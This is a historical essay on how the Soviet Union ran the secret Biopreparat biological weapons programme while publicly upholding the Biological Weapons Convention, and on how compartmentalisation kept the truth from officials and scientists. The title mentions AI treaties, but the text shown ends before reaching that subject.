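# Biopreparat and the Soviet Foreign Ministry: how a secret weapons programme was kept from treaty officials, and what it means for AI treaties

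## What was Biopreparat, and what had the Soviet Union promised?

Biopreparat was a Soviet organisation that publicly did pharmaceutical and biotechnological work and secretly ran much of the country's research and production capacity for biological weapons. The Soviet government created it in the early 1970s, while Soviet diplomats were helping to write the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. The Soviet Union was one of its three depositaries, the states that keep its official text and receive other countries' ratifications. The other two are the United States and the United Kingdom.

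The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three custodians, was therefore breaking it from the day it took effect. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, written testimony by the University of Maryland scholar Leitenberg (2014), dates the violation from 1975 and argues that Moscow could sustain it only through decades of deception. Throughout that time, Soviet diplomats defended the convention abroad. Some may have lied knowingly, and others may not have known what their state was doing. The difference matters because much thinking about arms control relies on officials who work on a treaty to bring its rules back to their own governments. It also matters for proposed AI treaties, in which governments would make promises about laboratories that few of their diplomats have seen inside.

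### The promise

Before 1975 the main international rule on biological weapons was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits using them but not possessing them. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office, describes the convention as a supplement to that protocol. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, a country profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, says the Soviet Union joined the protocol in 1928 and read it as a promise not to use the weapons first. The Soviet programme also dates from 1928, and its existence broke no treaty for more than four decades.

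Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, each state promises never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of kinds or in amounts that can't be justified for medical, protective or other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons and equipment for delivering them. Article II gave each state nine months to destroy whatever it had or convert it to peaceful use. Moscow declared that it had no biological weapons. Article III forbids states to transfer the weapons to anyone or help others get them.

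The next three articles cover compliance. Article IV requires each state, through its own constitutional processes, to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control. Article V requires the parties to consult and cooperate when a problem comes up. Article VI allows a state that finds another in breach to complain to the UN Security Council, with evidence, and requires every party to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

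Nothing in these articles creates an inspectorate. The British draft of the treaty would have banned research and provided for on-site verification, but Leitenberg notes that the American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions when they settled the final wording. A complaint to the Security Council was a weak substitute for inspection, because the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto an investigation of itself. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures, about such things as high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They added declarations about past offensive and defensive programmes only in 1991, and they set up no body to check any of the declarations.

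That left Article IV, and each government decided for itself how to carry it out. In January 1976 the heads of all US federal departments and agencies certified to the president that their organisations were in full compliance as of 26 December 1975, the end of the nine months allowed for destroying stocks. No foreign government had a right to inspect their facilities. Such a certificate is also only as reliable as the signer's knowledge of the laboratories they oversee.

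The wording of Article I makes such knowledge hard to get, because whether work is banned depends on its purpose and the quantities involved. A country that wants a vaccine against a disease has to keep and grow the organism that causes it, and the convention allows this. The same building, with the same equipment and many of the same staff, could therefore be used for lawful or unlawful work. A visitor or an official from another ministry could walk through it without learning which, but somebody who had read the plans and orders would know.

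### The programme

Leitenberg divides the Soviet programme after 1972 into four main parts: Biopreparat and the facilities of the Defence, Agriculture and Health Ministries. Together they had 40 to 50 sites for research, development and production, plus a large military testing ground on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea.

The Defence Ministry ran the oldest part of the programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016), a study for the US National Defense University, describes three military institutes, at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk. The Sverdlovsk institute became notorious for a deadly outbreak in the city in 1979. The ministry held the stockpiles, ran the main peacetime production plants and would have used the weapons in a war. From the early 1970s a small military body, the 15th Directorate, directed the ministry's work.

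Biopreparat, the new part of the programme, belonged on paper to a civilian ministry for the medical and microbiological industries, but Zilinskas writes that it actually reported to the 15th Directorate. According to NTI, the Defence Ministry was the only customer for its weapons work and supplied many of its key people. By 1990 Biopreparat had about 38 facilities, some of which did no weapons work. Their legitimate research and products were useful in their own right and also gave the other facilities a believable reason to exist. The programme as a whole also had at least seven or eight standby factories. Leitenberg says that together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for a major war.

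The Agriculture Ministry ran a sub-programme called Ekology, aimed at crops and livestock. The Health Ministry controlled a large network of institutes whose ordinary job was to contain natural epidemics, and the state also used them for research into defence against biological attack. Some reportedly supplied materials to the weapons institutes or did research with them, though it is unclear how often. Several institutes of the Academy of Sciences, the country's leading scientific body, also contributed.

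Outside counts of the sites differ. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* lists five military facilities and nearly 50 others under civilian cover, while NTI lists at least a dozen installations under the Defence Ministry alone. Part of the gap is probably due to writers defining a facility differently, since an institute, its branch and its storage site can count as one or as three. A standby production line inside a working medicines factory is similarly hard to count.

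The staff figures vary more, and for a similar reason. NTI reports an estimate of around 65,000 people for the whole complex, with 30,000 to 40,000 in Biopreparat, about 15,000 in the Defence Ministry's institutes and about 10,000 in the Agriculture Ministry's. These parts add up to between 55,000 and 65,000, so they match the total only at the top of the Biopreparat range, and only if the Health Ministry's staff are left out. NTI also counts about 9,000 "key scientists and engineers" within Biopreparat. The size of the Soviet effort can therefore be given as 9,000, 35,000 or 65,000, depending on whether the writer means Biopreparat's core specialists, all its staff or the entire complex. The two larger figures overstate the number of weapons workers, because some Biopreparat sites did only civilian work, and they don't show how many employees understood what the work was for.

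### The institutions around the table

Some of the people who ran this complex regularly met some of those who negotiated Soviet treaties. The Politburo, the small committee at the top of the Communist Party, made the final decisions on arms control. From 1969 it had a commission to supervise negotiations, which insiders called the Big Five. Savel'yev and Detinov, who spent years inside the system, describe the commission's work in *The Big Five* (1995). The staff of the Central Committee, the larger party body beneath the Politburo, prepared the resolutions and directives that set out what Soviet delegations could say and concede.

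The military's General Staff planned for war and judged which weapons the country needed, and so which ones it could give up in negotiations. The Military-Industrial Commission, or VPK from its Russian initials, oversaw the development and procurement of all weapons and helped work out negotiating positions. The KGB, the security and intelligence service, also had a say in those positions and guarded secrets that the talks might touch on. The Foreign Ministry conducted the negotiations, answered other governments' questions and defended Soviet conduct in public.

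A working group below the Big Five did the detailed preparation. Porfirenko's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (2007), an archive catalogue, lists the group's five members: the Defence Ministry, the Foreign Ministry, the KGB, the VPK and the Central Committee's departments for defence and foreign relations. Some 30 to 40 people attended its meetings. CNA (2024), an American research organisation, considers the Big Five and the working group a useful reference point for a "fully engaged interagency process" and finds nothing comparable for arms control in Russia today.

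That may be fair for missiles, which the catalogue shows taking up most of the group's time, but the system worked poorly for biological weapons. Two of the five seats belonged to bodies that were running the secret programme. The Defence Ministry directed the military part through the 15th Directorate, and Leitenberg names senior VPK officials among the small circle who kept the whole programme going. Foreign Ministry officials sat with both, but they did not learn what went on in the laboratories simply by sitting with them.

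A carrier of treaty norms is an official or office inside a government that knows a treaty's rules and presses the rest of the government to keep them. The Foreign Ministry was the obvious candidate in Moscow, because it had negotiated the convention and had to answer to other countries for Soviet compliance.

### What the evidence is

Most of what outsiders know about the programme first came from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's first deputy director, went to the United States in 1992. Western intelligence services had suspected a programme for years, but its full size surprised them.

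The fullest account is a 900-page history that Leitenberg and Zilinskas published in 2012. According to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review on the Federation of American Scientists' website, they spent about a decade interviewing roughly a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists and dozens of other sources, and learned far more this way than from declassified government records. In the book, they warn of "large gaps".

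Nearly all of this testimony comes from Biopreparat, and Zilinskas points out that even its managers lacked the clearance to follow decisions at the top. They had often picked up what they knew about the military's plans from officers they worked with, sometimes in relaxed moments. Their testimony is good evidence about their own institutes but much weaker evidence of what the Politburo or the General Staff intended. Former weapons scientists also have an obvious interest in how their own role is seen.

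Some details are also disputed or unsupported. Outside experts dispute Alibek's claim about a Soviet biological attack during the Second World War, and Leitenberg found no evidence for the intercontinental missile warhead reported in other accounts. Leitenberg and his co-author Zilinskas even disagree about when Pasechnik defected, with Zilinskas putting it in March 1989 and Leitenberg in late October. These problems cast little doubt on the programme's existence, because Western aid projects later gave outsiders access to the Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry sites, and the Russian government admitted the violation for a time in 1992.

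The military has said far less. Zilinskas writes that none of the officers and officials who ran the programme has spoken about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. He cites interviews about Cold War strategy that American researchers conducted with senior Soviet military planners and analysts between 1990 and 1993. The results fill two volumes, neither of which contains the word "biology" or "biological", although Pasechnik had already told his story to British and American intelligence.

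The Katayev papers are the most valuable source on the Foreign Ministry's role. Vitaly Katayev was a missile engineer who joined the Central Committee's defence industry staff in 1974 and helped to organise the arms control working group. He died in 2001, and the Hoover Institution, a research centre and archive at Stanford University, acquired his papers the next year. They fill 20 boxes and are open to researchers. Most concern missiles and conventional forces. Porfirenko lists only a few biological items, mainly in the files on chemical weapons, but they include draft instructions for Soviet delegates, a paper on the Sverdlovsk outbreak and a draft letter from the Soviet foreign minister to his American counterpart about the Soviet biological programme.

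These are working documents from inside the government, which makes them better evidence than a memory recorded ten years later. But a genuine memorandum may still contain false statements, because by Leitenberg's account, military officials habitually lied to the Politburo and to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. The Central Committee documents available to Leitenberg also cover only 1986 to 1992. Historians have to rely on later recollections and inference for the years in which Moscow signed the convention and decided to expand the programme.

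The largest gap in the evidence concerns the Defence Ministry. Its records on the programme are closed, and foreign inspectors have never been allowed to examine its three main biological laboratories. Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the former offensive programme, and since Vladimir Putin came to power the government has maintained that no such programme existed. Some American intelligence reports also remain secret. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish whom the weapons were meant for or in what circumstances the Soviet Union would have used them, and Leitenberg could not say whether or when the military work had stopped.

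## How could Moscow sign the ban and expand the programme at the same time?

While Soviet diplomats negotiated the convention, scientists and generals in Moscow argued for a larger weapons programme. The leading scientist among them was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a young chemist at the Academy of Sciences. His main military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who already ran the armed forces' biological work. Moscow could sign the convention and still expand the programme because no inspectors would check whether it complied.

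The treaty's dates are firm, and most appear in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*, a short official history with the treaty's text. The dates for the weapons programme come largely from people who heard about the decisions later, and they differ by up to four years. Zilinskas places the decision to expand the programme between 1969 and 1971 in some passages and in about 1972 in others. Leitenberg places it at the very end of 1971. A later director of Ovchinnikov's institute dated the first decree to 1973.

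| Date | Treaty | Weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| August 1967 | | A secret decree calls for chemical and biological preparations to match American ones |
| 10 July 1969 | Britain presents a draft ban on biological weapons alone | |
| 19 September 1969 | The Soviet Union and its allies answer with a draft that also covers chemical weapons | |
| 25 November 1969 | President Nixon renounces biological warfare | |
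| 1970 or early 1971 | | Ovchinnikov sends a memorandum to the Central Committee, by Pasechnik's second-hand account |
| 30 March 1971 | The Soviet Union reverses its position and presents a draft on biological weapons alone | |
| 1971, month unknown | | A top-secret edict orders the creation of Biopreparat, according to Zilinskas |
| 5 August 1971 | The United States and the Soviet Union present identical drafts | |
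| December 1971 | The UN General Assembly endorses the convention on 16 December | The Central Committee approves the expansion at the end of the year, according to Leitenberg |
| 1972 | The convention opens for signature on 10 April | The 15th Directorate replaces an older military directorate in about this year |
| 1973 | | First decree, according to the later institute director |
| February 1975 | The Soviet Union ratifies | |
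| 26 March 1975 | The convention takes effect | |
| 24 June 1975 | The Soviet Union declares that it has no biological weapons | Work continues |

How calculated the deception looks depends on when the leadership decided to expand the programme. If it decided in 1969 or 1970, its reversal on the treaty in March 1971 may have been part of the same plan. If it decided at the end of 1971, within weeks of the UN vote, it knew the exact text of the treaty that the programme would break. If it decided in 1973, it had already signed the treaty.

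The dates may also belong to different documents. A decision in principle, an order to set up Biopreparat and a decree assigning work to particular institutes could easily date from three different years. The institute director was discussing decrees that involved his own institute, so he may have had no reason to mention an earlier one. Nobody outside the Russian state can check this, because the government still keeps the decrees secret.

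### What the negotiators dropped

In 1968 Fred Mulley, a British minister, suggested that governments deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones because agreement on biological weapons looked easier. *July 2019 selections* (2019), from the CBW Events chronology project, includes the text he presented the next year. Moscow objected for nearly two years. Its representative argued that the Geneva Protocol had treated the two kinds of weapon together and that a separate treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. The United States replied that many states kept chemical weapons to deter others from using them and would want reliable assurances before giving them up, and that a biological ban shouldn't have to wait for that.

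The Soviet change of position in March 1971 pleased American officials. To explain it, Guhin recalled in *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* that the Soviet ambassador in Geneva, Roshchin, had hinted that Moscow might make such a shift once the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol. Guhin thought Moscow now expected ratification soon, but the United States did not ratify until January 1975. The available Central Committee documents were written too late to show whether he was right.

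The American and Soviet co-chairmen of the Geneva talks then worked out a common text, which dropped the British draft's ban on research. Leitenberg says they also deleted on-site verification, but the British draft never included it.

Article II of the British draft would have banned research "aimed at production" of prohibited agents and equipment. The Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971), which both superpowers presented that August, has no such clause. It does forbid states to "develop" the weapons, a word missing from the 1969 British list of banned activities. Work on a new weapon therefore became unlawful at some point before production, but the treaty doesn't define where research ends and development begins.

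It is unclear who wanted the research clause removed. William Rogers, the American secretary of state, told Nixon in April 1971 that the most significant difference between the British and Soviet drafts was that only the British one banned the use of biological weapons. Joseph Godber, a British minister, gave Parliament a similar account that November, listing the ban on use and a procedure for complaints about use as the differences (Hansard, 1971). Neither man mentioned research, so it had probably stopped being a point of dispute by then.

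The reasons for leaving out inspection are much better documented. George Thomson, another British minister, told Parliament in 1969 that inspection of biological installations would have to be so intrusive that many states would find it politically unacceptable (Hansard). American officials had reached the same view. Kissinger told Nixon in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that effective inspection would be extraordinarily intrusive "to us as well as to the USSR". All the American agencies considered a complaints procedure the only attainable system. They also thought it adequate, partly because they doubted that biological weapons were of much use.

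Other governments knew that the convention lacked a means of verifying compliance. France abstained in the UN vote and refused to sign. Its representative warned, in a speech that appears in CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology*, that the convention was a step towards "disarmament without control". Other treaties of the period had some means of verification. Tuzmukhamedov notes in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the Soviet-American missile agreements on satellites and other remote sensors.

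The Soviet and American negotiators removed the UN Secretary-General's independent role. Under the British draft, a state that believed it had suffered a biological attack could complain to him. A companion Security Council resolution would have asked him in advance to prepare to investigate such complaints without delay. The August 1971 text sent all complaints to the Council instead.

This weakened the treaty, but it probably made little difference to Biopreparat. Even in the British version, a complaint about secret production would have gone to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Secretary-General could have acted on his own only if somebody had used the weapons.

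Britain fought hardest for the ban on use. Its ambassador, Henry Hainworth, argued on 10 August 1971 that some states had joined the Geneva Protocol while reserving a right to retaliate in kind. He warned that if that right survived, governments might become suspicious of each other's innocent laboratory work. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff also regretted the loss of the ban on use. The final text has no separate article on use, but its first article gained the words "never in any circumstances", which Tuzmukhamedov reads as giving up any right to retaliate.

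The final text also added the word "protective" to its list of permitted purposes. Defence against biological attack was reasonable to permit, and Britain and the United States were doing such work themselves. But the wording also gave a military laboratory a lawful explanation for having dangerous organisms. Godber called the result the "best available compromise".

### Who decided to expand

Soviet biology was weak when Ovchinnikov began his campaign. From the 1930s until 1964 the leadership had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected modern genetics, and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still didn't understand molecular biology. The weapons programme had stagnated too. Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, later claimed that by the late 1960s it was producing so little that the military command considered closing it.

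Ovchinnikov was as capable in politics as in chemistry. He joined the Communist Party in 1962 and became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties. Soon afterwards he was advising the VPK and was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. By Pasechnik's account, his memorandum urged the Central Committee to apply the new biology to weapons and to commit large state resources to the work for many years, as it had done with the atomic bomb. Pasechnik never read the memorandum, but friends in the Academy described it to him. He was certain that Ovchinnikov would not have sent it without the backing of senior academicians, including the Academy's president, Mstislav Keldysh.

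The memorandum relied on a technology that barely existed. Ovchinnikov's colleague Aleksandr Baev dated the beginning of genetic engineering to experiments by American scientists in 1972 and 1973. In 1970 Ovchinnikov could point to promising Western papers and new American funding for genetics, but hardly to a working method. He could still argue that the Pentagon would probably use such a method once one existed, and few officials in Moscow knew enough biology to disagree.

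He also needed an ally in the armed forces. Smirnov, a military doctor, had run the Red Army's medical service during the Second World War and later served as health minister. Since the early 1950s he had headed the General Staff directorate that dealt with biological weapons, and he later led the 15th Directorate until he retired in 1985. Some Defence Ministry officials thought that his programme achieved little and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Nixon's renunciation may have strengthened their case, because Washington had concluded that biological weapons were not militarily useful.

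Smirnov therefore had a strong reason to say that the Americans were secretly continuing their weapons work with better methods. Zilinskas infers that he probably did, but some of the evidence for this is poor. Zilinskas writes that Smirnov had "undoubtedly" received two articles about genetic or "ethnic" weapons. One appeared in an American army journal in 1970. The other, by two retired Soviet generals, came out in 1977, years too late to have influenced the decision.

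The General Staff probably made the final decision on what the programme would be. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet strategist, told American interviewers that Brezhnev, the party leader, hated thinking about military questions and let the defence minister determine what forces the country needed. Vitaly Tsygichko, an analyst at a Soviet research institute, said that the Politburo left all weapons procurement to the Defence Ministry, with almost no oversight. Zilinskas concludes from this that the Politburo also delegated the decision on biological weapons.

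That is plausible, but neither man was talking about biological weapons. Later in the same study, Zilinskas writes that the Politburo itself decided to expand the programme. Both statements could be true if the generals worked out what they wanted and the political leaders approved it. Ovchinnikov had access to Brezhnev, and officials who knew that the leader favoured something tended to carry it out without asking questions.

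The VPK's part in the original policy decision is harder to establish. Zilinskas believes it had little or none, because the bodies that normally dealt with new weapons knew almost nothing about modern biotechnology. But the VPK had Ovchinnikov as an adviser, and it later became crucial to the programme's survival.

The Foreign Ministry is absent from his diagram of how the Soviet state decided on new weapons in the 1970s. The diagram includes the Politburo, the Central Committee, the VPK, the Defence Ministry, the General Staff, nine industrial ministries and the Academy of Sciences. It describes the general system, not the meetings of 1971, so it can't prove that no diplomat heard about the plan, and it doesn't show what the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, knew. But it suggests that the Foreign Ministry had no opportunity to object to a weapon that would break a treaty, whereas the Defence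 Ministry and the VPK could object to a treaty that threatened their work because they helped to prepare arms control positions.

### Why they wanted both

Former weapons scientists most readily cite money as the explanation. Nearly all those whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed regarded Ovchinnikov as the person who did most to win political support. Several said he had no personal interest in the weapons and wanted influence and funds for his favoured researchers. He supposedly complained that the Central Committee would refuse to pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas admits the remark may be apocryphal.

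Later events fit this account. In 1974 a further edict promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. The later director of Ovchinnikov's institute recalled, with admiration, that five Academy institutes were among the main recipients of work under the secret decrees. Scientific ambition explains well who made the proposal and why it came when it did, but it explains less well why the generals, who could have spent the money on missiles, agreed to it.

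Soviet leaders may have hoped for an advantage that no other country would know about. The General Staff believed that the United States was ahead in missile quality, nuclear command systems and naval forces. Zilinskas reasons that secret weapons would have looked like a way to catch up, because nobody would have prepared a defence against them. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the Soviet Union should go along with the capitalists for a while, because it needed their credits and technology, but continue its "massive military programs".

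On this view, Moscow gained from signing the convention and gave up little. Rogers had recommended it to Nixon because it would bind other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted alone. Moscow could likewise see the treaty as a way to bind the United States, since it would turn Nixon's renunciation, which a later president could have withdrawn, into a legal obligation. In return, the Soviet Union only had to make a promise that nobody could verify.

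This explanation has difficulties too. No available Soviet document records the motive, and a secret weapon can't deter anyone. Leitenberg also found that the delivery systems the Soviet military produced could not reach the United States, apart from Alaska, which leaves Europe and China as the likely targets. Many of the scientists he and Zilinskas interviewed thought the target was China. China had fought Soviet troops on their border in 1969, but it took no part in the negotiations and did not sign the convention, so the treaty gave Moscow no advantage over it.

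Soviet officials also said they did not believe that the Americans had stopped developing biological weapons. In August 1972 the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, and he complained that the visit was superficial. Former Soviet weapons scientists said KGB officers had told them in briefings that the United States still had an offensive programme and that the Soviet Union had to keep up. An American deception operation had encouraged the same belief until 1971, though Leitenberg concluded that it did not affect the Soviet decision.

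This explanation is the weakest account of what the leaders themselves thought. By most datings, Petrovsky's visit came after the decision, and the briefings show only what laboratory staff heard. Senior intelligence officers probably knew that the American programme had ended, and Leitenberg says that their agencies never found a site where it could have continued. The claim was still useful for persuading doubtful generals and reassuring scientists. Leaders who seriously feared hidden American laboratories would have had a reason to demand inspections, but inspectors in the Soviet Union might have found its own military institutes.

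Those institutes made expansion easier. The historian and former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff found a reference to the decree of August 1967 in a Central Committee index. The decree called for preparations to match an American programme, which existed at the time. By 1971 the Soviet Union had buildings, staff, a test site and a general whose career depended on them. Complying with the convention would have meant closing much of this. The officials most likely to argue for closure on treaty grounds worked in the Foreign Ministry, and they had no recognised part in the decision.

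After signing the convention, the leadership had three more years to reconsider before becoming bound by it. It ratified in February 1975, and the nine months allowed for destroying stocks began on 26 March. The American army had already destroyed its stocks, with reporters watching. On 24 June the Soviet Union declared that it had no such weapons and therefore nothing to destroy. The declaration was false because the Defence Ministry still had stocks from the older programme, but Soviet diplomats had to defend it as the official position.

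## How was the programme kept secret inside the Soviet government?

The false declaration of June 1975 could go unexposed only as long as the people who knew it was false could not prove it or say so. The state used compartmentalisation to control what the programme's many thousands of employees knew, so that each person learned only the secret information their task required.

The Soviet government kept the programme secret long before it was illegal. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said in a speech that the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to use biological weapons if an enemy used them first. Zilinskas writes that the civilian leaders thought this a gross indiscretion, because they wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had such weapons.

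After the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, a leak could do more harm. Moscow could admit that it had nuclear weapons, and it had to if they were to deter anyone. A foreign government that discovered a Soviet biological weapons factory would have found a treaty violation, whereas a nuclear weapons factory would have revealed only a military secret. The state therefore had to hide the biological programme's existence as well as its details.

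*Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) compares the programme's secrecy to that of the Soviet nuclear complex and does not rank it higher. But fewer people needed to know the truth about the biological programme. Diplomats negotiating missile limits had to know something about Soviet missiles, but a diplomat could defend the biological convention with only the official denial, and he would probably deliver it better if he believed it.

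### Clearances and legends

According to Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, the Soviet government gave every secret activity a legend, a cover story that made it look peaceful or defensive. Biopreparat's institutes had two legends. The open legend, for local people and ordinary visitors, was that an institute did civilian work. About 15 per cent of the work was civilian, partly to support this story. The closed legend, for people who could see that something secret was going on, was that the institute was developing defences against biological attack.

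Only staff with a special "F" clearance had official access to the truth. The letter probably came from Ferment, the code name for the work on weapons against people. At Vector, Biopreparat's large virus institute near Novosibirsk, about 30 of the 4,200 staff held the clearance. The total presumably includes drivers, cleaners and builders, so a larger share of the scientists would have held it. Even so, most of Vector's researchers must have worked under one of the legends.

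The defensive story was convincing because a defensive programme, Problem 5, did exist. The Health Ministry's anti-plague institutes led it from the 1960s. Biopreparat's weapons scientists knew about Problem 5 because it was their cover. The Problem 5 scientists, except perhaps some institute directors, were not told about Ferment, but they had to report certain findings to Biopreparat and the Defence Ministry. Military analysts followed all the research at the anti-plague institutes and asked the Health Ministry for whatever material they wanted.

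The defensive story also fitted the treaty's exception for protective work, so an official who knew the treaty well would have had no legal objection to it and might even have found it more reassuring than a layman would.

### Addresses, files and guards

Secret institutes used post-office box numbers in place of names and addresses. The 15th Directorate was Box A-1968. In an interview that lasted less than ten minutes, a recruiter told Alibek only that he worked for an organisation attached to the Council of Ministers and that the job involved "biological defense". He told Alibek not to mention the interview even to his parents. Alibek expected to be sent to Moscow because of the reference to the Council of Ministers. But when he graduated from a military medical course in 1975, his letter of assignment gave a box number, and an officer had to explain that this meant Omutninsk, a small town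 in western Russia.

Military staff at Biopreparat posed as ordinary scientists. When Alibek arrived at Omutninsk in uniform, his commander rebuked him. He later carried two internal passports, one showing his army rank and the other describing him as a civilian employee. Alibek and Handelman write that a senior general administered the budget inside a special department of the state planning committee, because the government considered the figures too secret for the civilian officials who handled the rest of the economy.

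Each institute had two KGB departments, the First and the Second, which handled security, records and all communications. At Biopreparat's Moscow headquarters, the First Department occupied the third floor and had the building's only copying machine. Apart from security staff, only Alibek and the director, Yury Kalinin, could go in. When a KGB officer brought secret papers to Alibek's office, the secretary had to leave, and the officer stayed while Alibek read them. Once a month, security officers sent senior staff out of their offices and searched for hidden microphones, though some staff suspected the officers were checking microphones they had planted themselves.

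These controls let the KGB restrict contact between institutes as well as guard against leaks. A scientist could not easily copy a secret document, or write to a colleague at another institute about secret work, without going through KGB officers.

Top officials used the euphemism "Special Problems" in the Politburo documents that Leitenberg describes, which discuss the programme from November 1986. A typist or Central Committee staff member who saw the phrase on an agenda would not have learned what the meeting was about. The euphemism doesn't show that Politburo members themselves were ignorant, since people also use code words for things they understand.

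### What scientists heard about the convention

*Pravda*, the Communist Party's daily, reported that the convention had taken effect, but did not print Article I, which contains the ban, or Article II, which contains the duty to destroy existing stocks. A scientist who relied on the paper could not have compared his own work with the rules.

Scientists at the Defence Ministry's institutes heard about the convention from their superiors, who told them that the United States was breaking it and that their own job was to defend the motherland. Scientists at Biopreparat have said that nobody told them about the treaty, but Alibek recalled that a KGB officer called in the new arrivals at Omutninsk one at a time in 1975. The officer told him that an international treaty banned making biological weapons and that both the Soviet Union and the United States had signed it, but "we believe that the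 Americans are lying". Alibek replied that he believed this too. The conversation took five minutes, and he says that no official ever raised a question of ethics with him again.

Both accounts could be true, because Alibek was a newly commissioned army officer and the KGB may have handled civilian recruits differently. Former weapons scientists also have a motive to say they had never heard of the treaty, since it excuses their work. Alibek says he had heard of it, which makes his story more credible on this point, though he published it 24 years after the event.

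The KGB repeated its claim about the Americans in briefings that, according to Zilinskas, were compulsory for all the laboratory scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed. Some of the scientists thought the briefings were a crude appeal to patriotism. The officers never produced evidence for the claim, and the scientists had no way to look for it. But those who knew about the treaty could use the claim to dismiss the most awkward objection to their work, by telling themselves that the Americans had already made the treaty worthless.

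### One question, several answers

Suppose a regional government official in the late 1970s wants to know whether the Omutninsk plant does offensive work. The inquiry is imaginary, but the answers come from accounts by former insiders.

He begins in the town, where people tell him the plant makes pesticides and other farm chemicals. This is partly true, because a factory on the site has made biological pesticides since the 1960s. Much of what he can see fits the story. Trucks come and go, children play in one part of the compound, and the guards at the gate wear no uniforms, but the electric fence around the working area is harder to explain.

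So he asks the plant's managers, who tell him that the research is defensive and therefore secret. Zilinskas cites a Biopreparat scientist who said that a curious regional official would get this answer. The answer explains the fence and gives him a reason to stop asking, because he has no clearance for defence secrets.

If the official persists, he might approach a junior scientist at the plant. The scientist has signed a pledge of silence and a form that describes the work as top-secret defensive research, so he will either repeat that description or refuse to talk. The official could also ask the director of an anti-plague institute. If the director were willing to discuss Problem 5 at all, he could sincerely say that the country had a secret defensive programme, because he would probably know nothing of an offensive one.

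The official might then write to Moscow. The plant's address in official correspondence is Box B-8389, and the KGB handles its communications, so his letter could prompt a visit from a security officer. The few people with F clearance know that the answer to his question is yes, but they are not allowed to tell anyone without that clearance. He could end up with several answers that supported one another even if only the managers had lied to him.

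### How many people were really ignorant?

Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, thought that only someone very naive could have failed to understand what the work was for. But Zilinskas writes that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not know about the overall programme and so were unaware of the purpose of their work.

The two men may be talking about different things. A person is formally ignorant if nobody has told him the truth or shown him a document containing it. The F clearance kept many people formally ignorant, and the figure from Vector measures that. It can't show how many of the other 4,170 employees had worked out the truth for themselves.

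Alibek's memories suggest that many people suspected the truth. He assumed from the start that the recruiter's talk of defence was not the whole truth, because growing up in the Soviet Union had taught him to expect this. Some of his classmates guessed that he was going to a secret biological facility, and one joked that he would not live long. At headquarters he and his colleagues kept up what he calls the "fiction" that the secretaries knew nothing. He never told his driver what happened in the meetings they drove to, but he imagined that the man drew his own conclusions.

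Still, these were mostly people close to the centre or recruits with medical training. A technician who grew bacteria could more plausibly have been ignorant of the purpose, since the procedure is the same for a vaccine, a pesticide or a weapon. What seemed obvious to Domaradskij, a senior scientist, may not have been obvious to someone who prepared one ingredient and never saw the rest. Ignorance is least plausible among the teams that went each year to the test site in the Aral Sea.

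The state benefited from not officially telling employees about the weapons programme, even where few were unaware of it. An employee who had only guessed had no documents to show a foreign government, and he couldn't safely discuss his suspicions with people at another institute. Pasechnik and Alibek, the defectors who did most to expose the programme, had both been senior enough to know a great deal about it.

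### What secrecy cost

Some of the damage from secrecy was scientific. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that clandestine programmes suffer because secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge among the people doing the work. According to a scholars' discussion of her book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*), secrecy, rigid central planning, shortages and political interference led Soviet staff to concentrate on following the "correct" procedure, and some even faked results. Her argument doesn't separate the effect of secrecy from that of the other three, which also troubled much less secretive Soviet industries. Despite these problems, the programme produced weapons in very large quantities.

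Secret organisations also stole information from each other. Two former anti-plague scientists said KGB men broke into a colleague's office safe at the institute in Rostov and took all his handwritten research notes.

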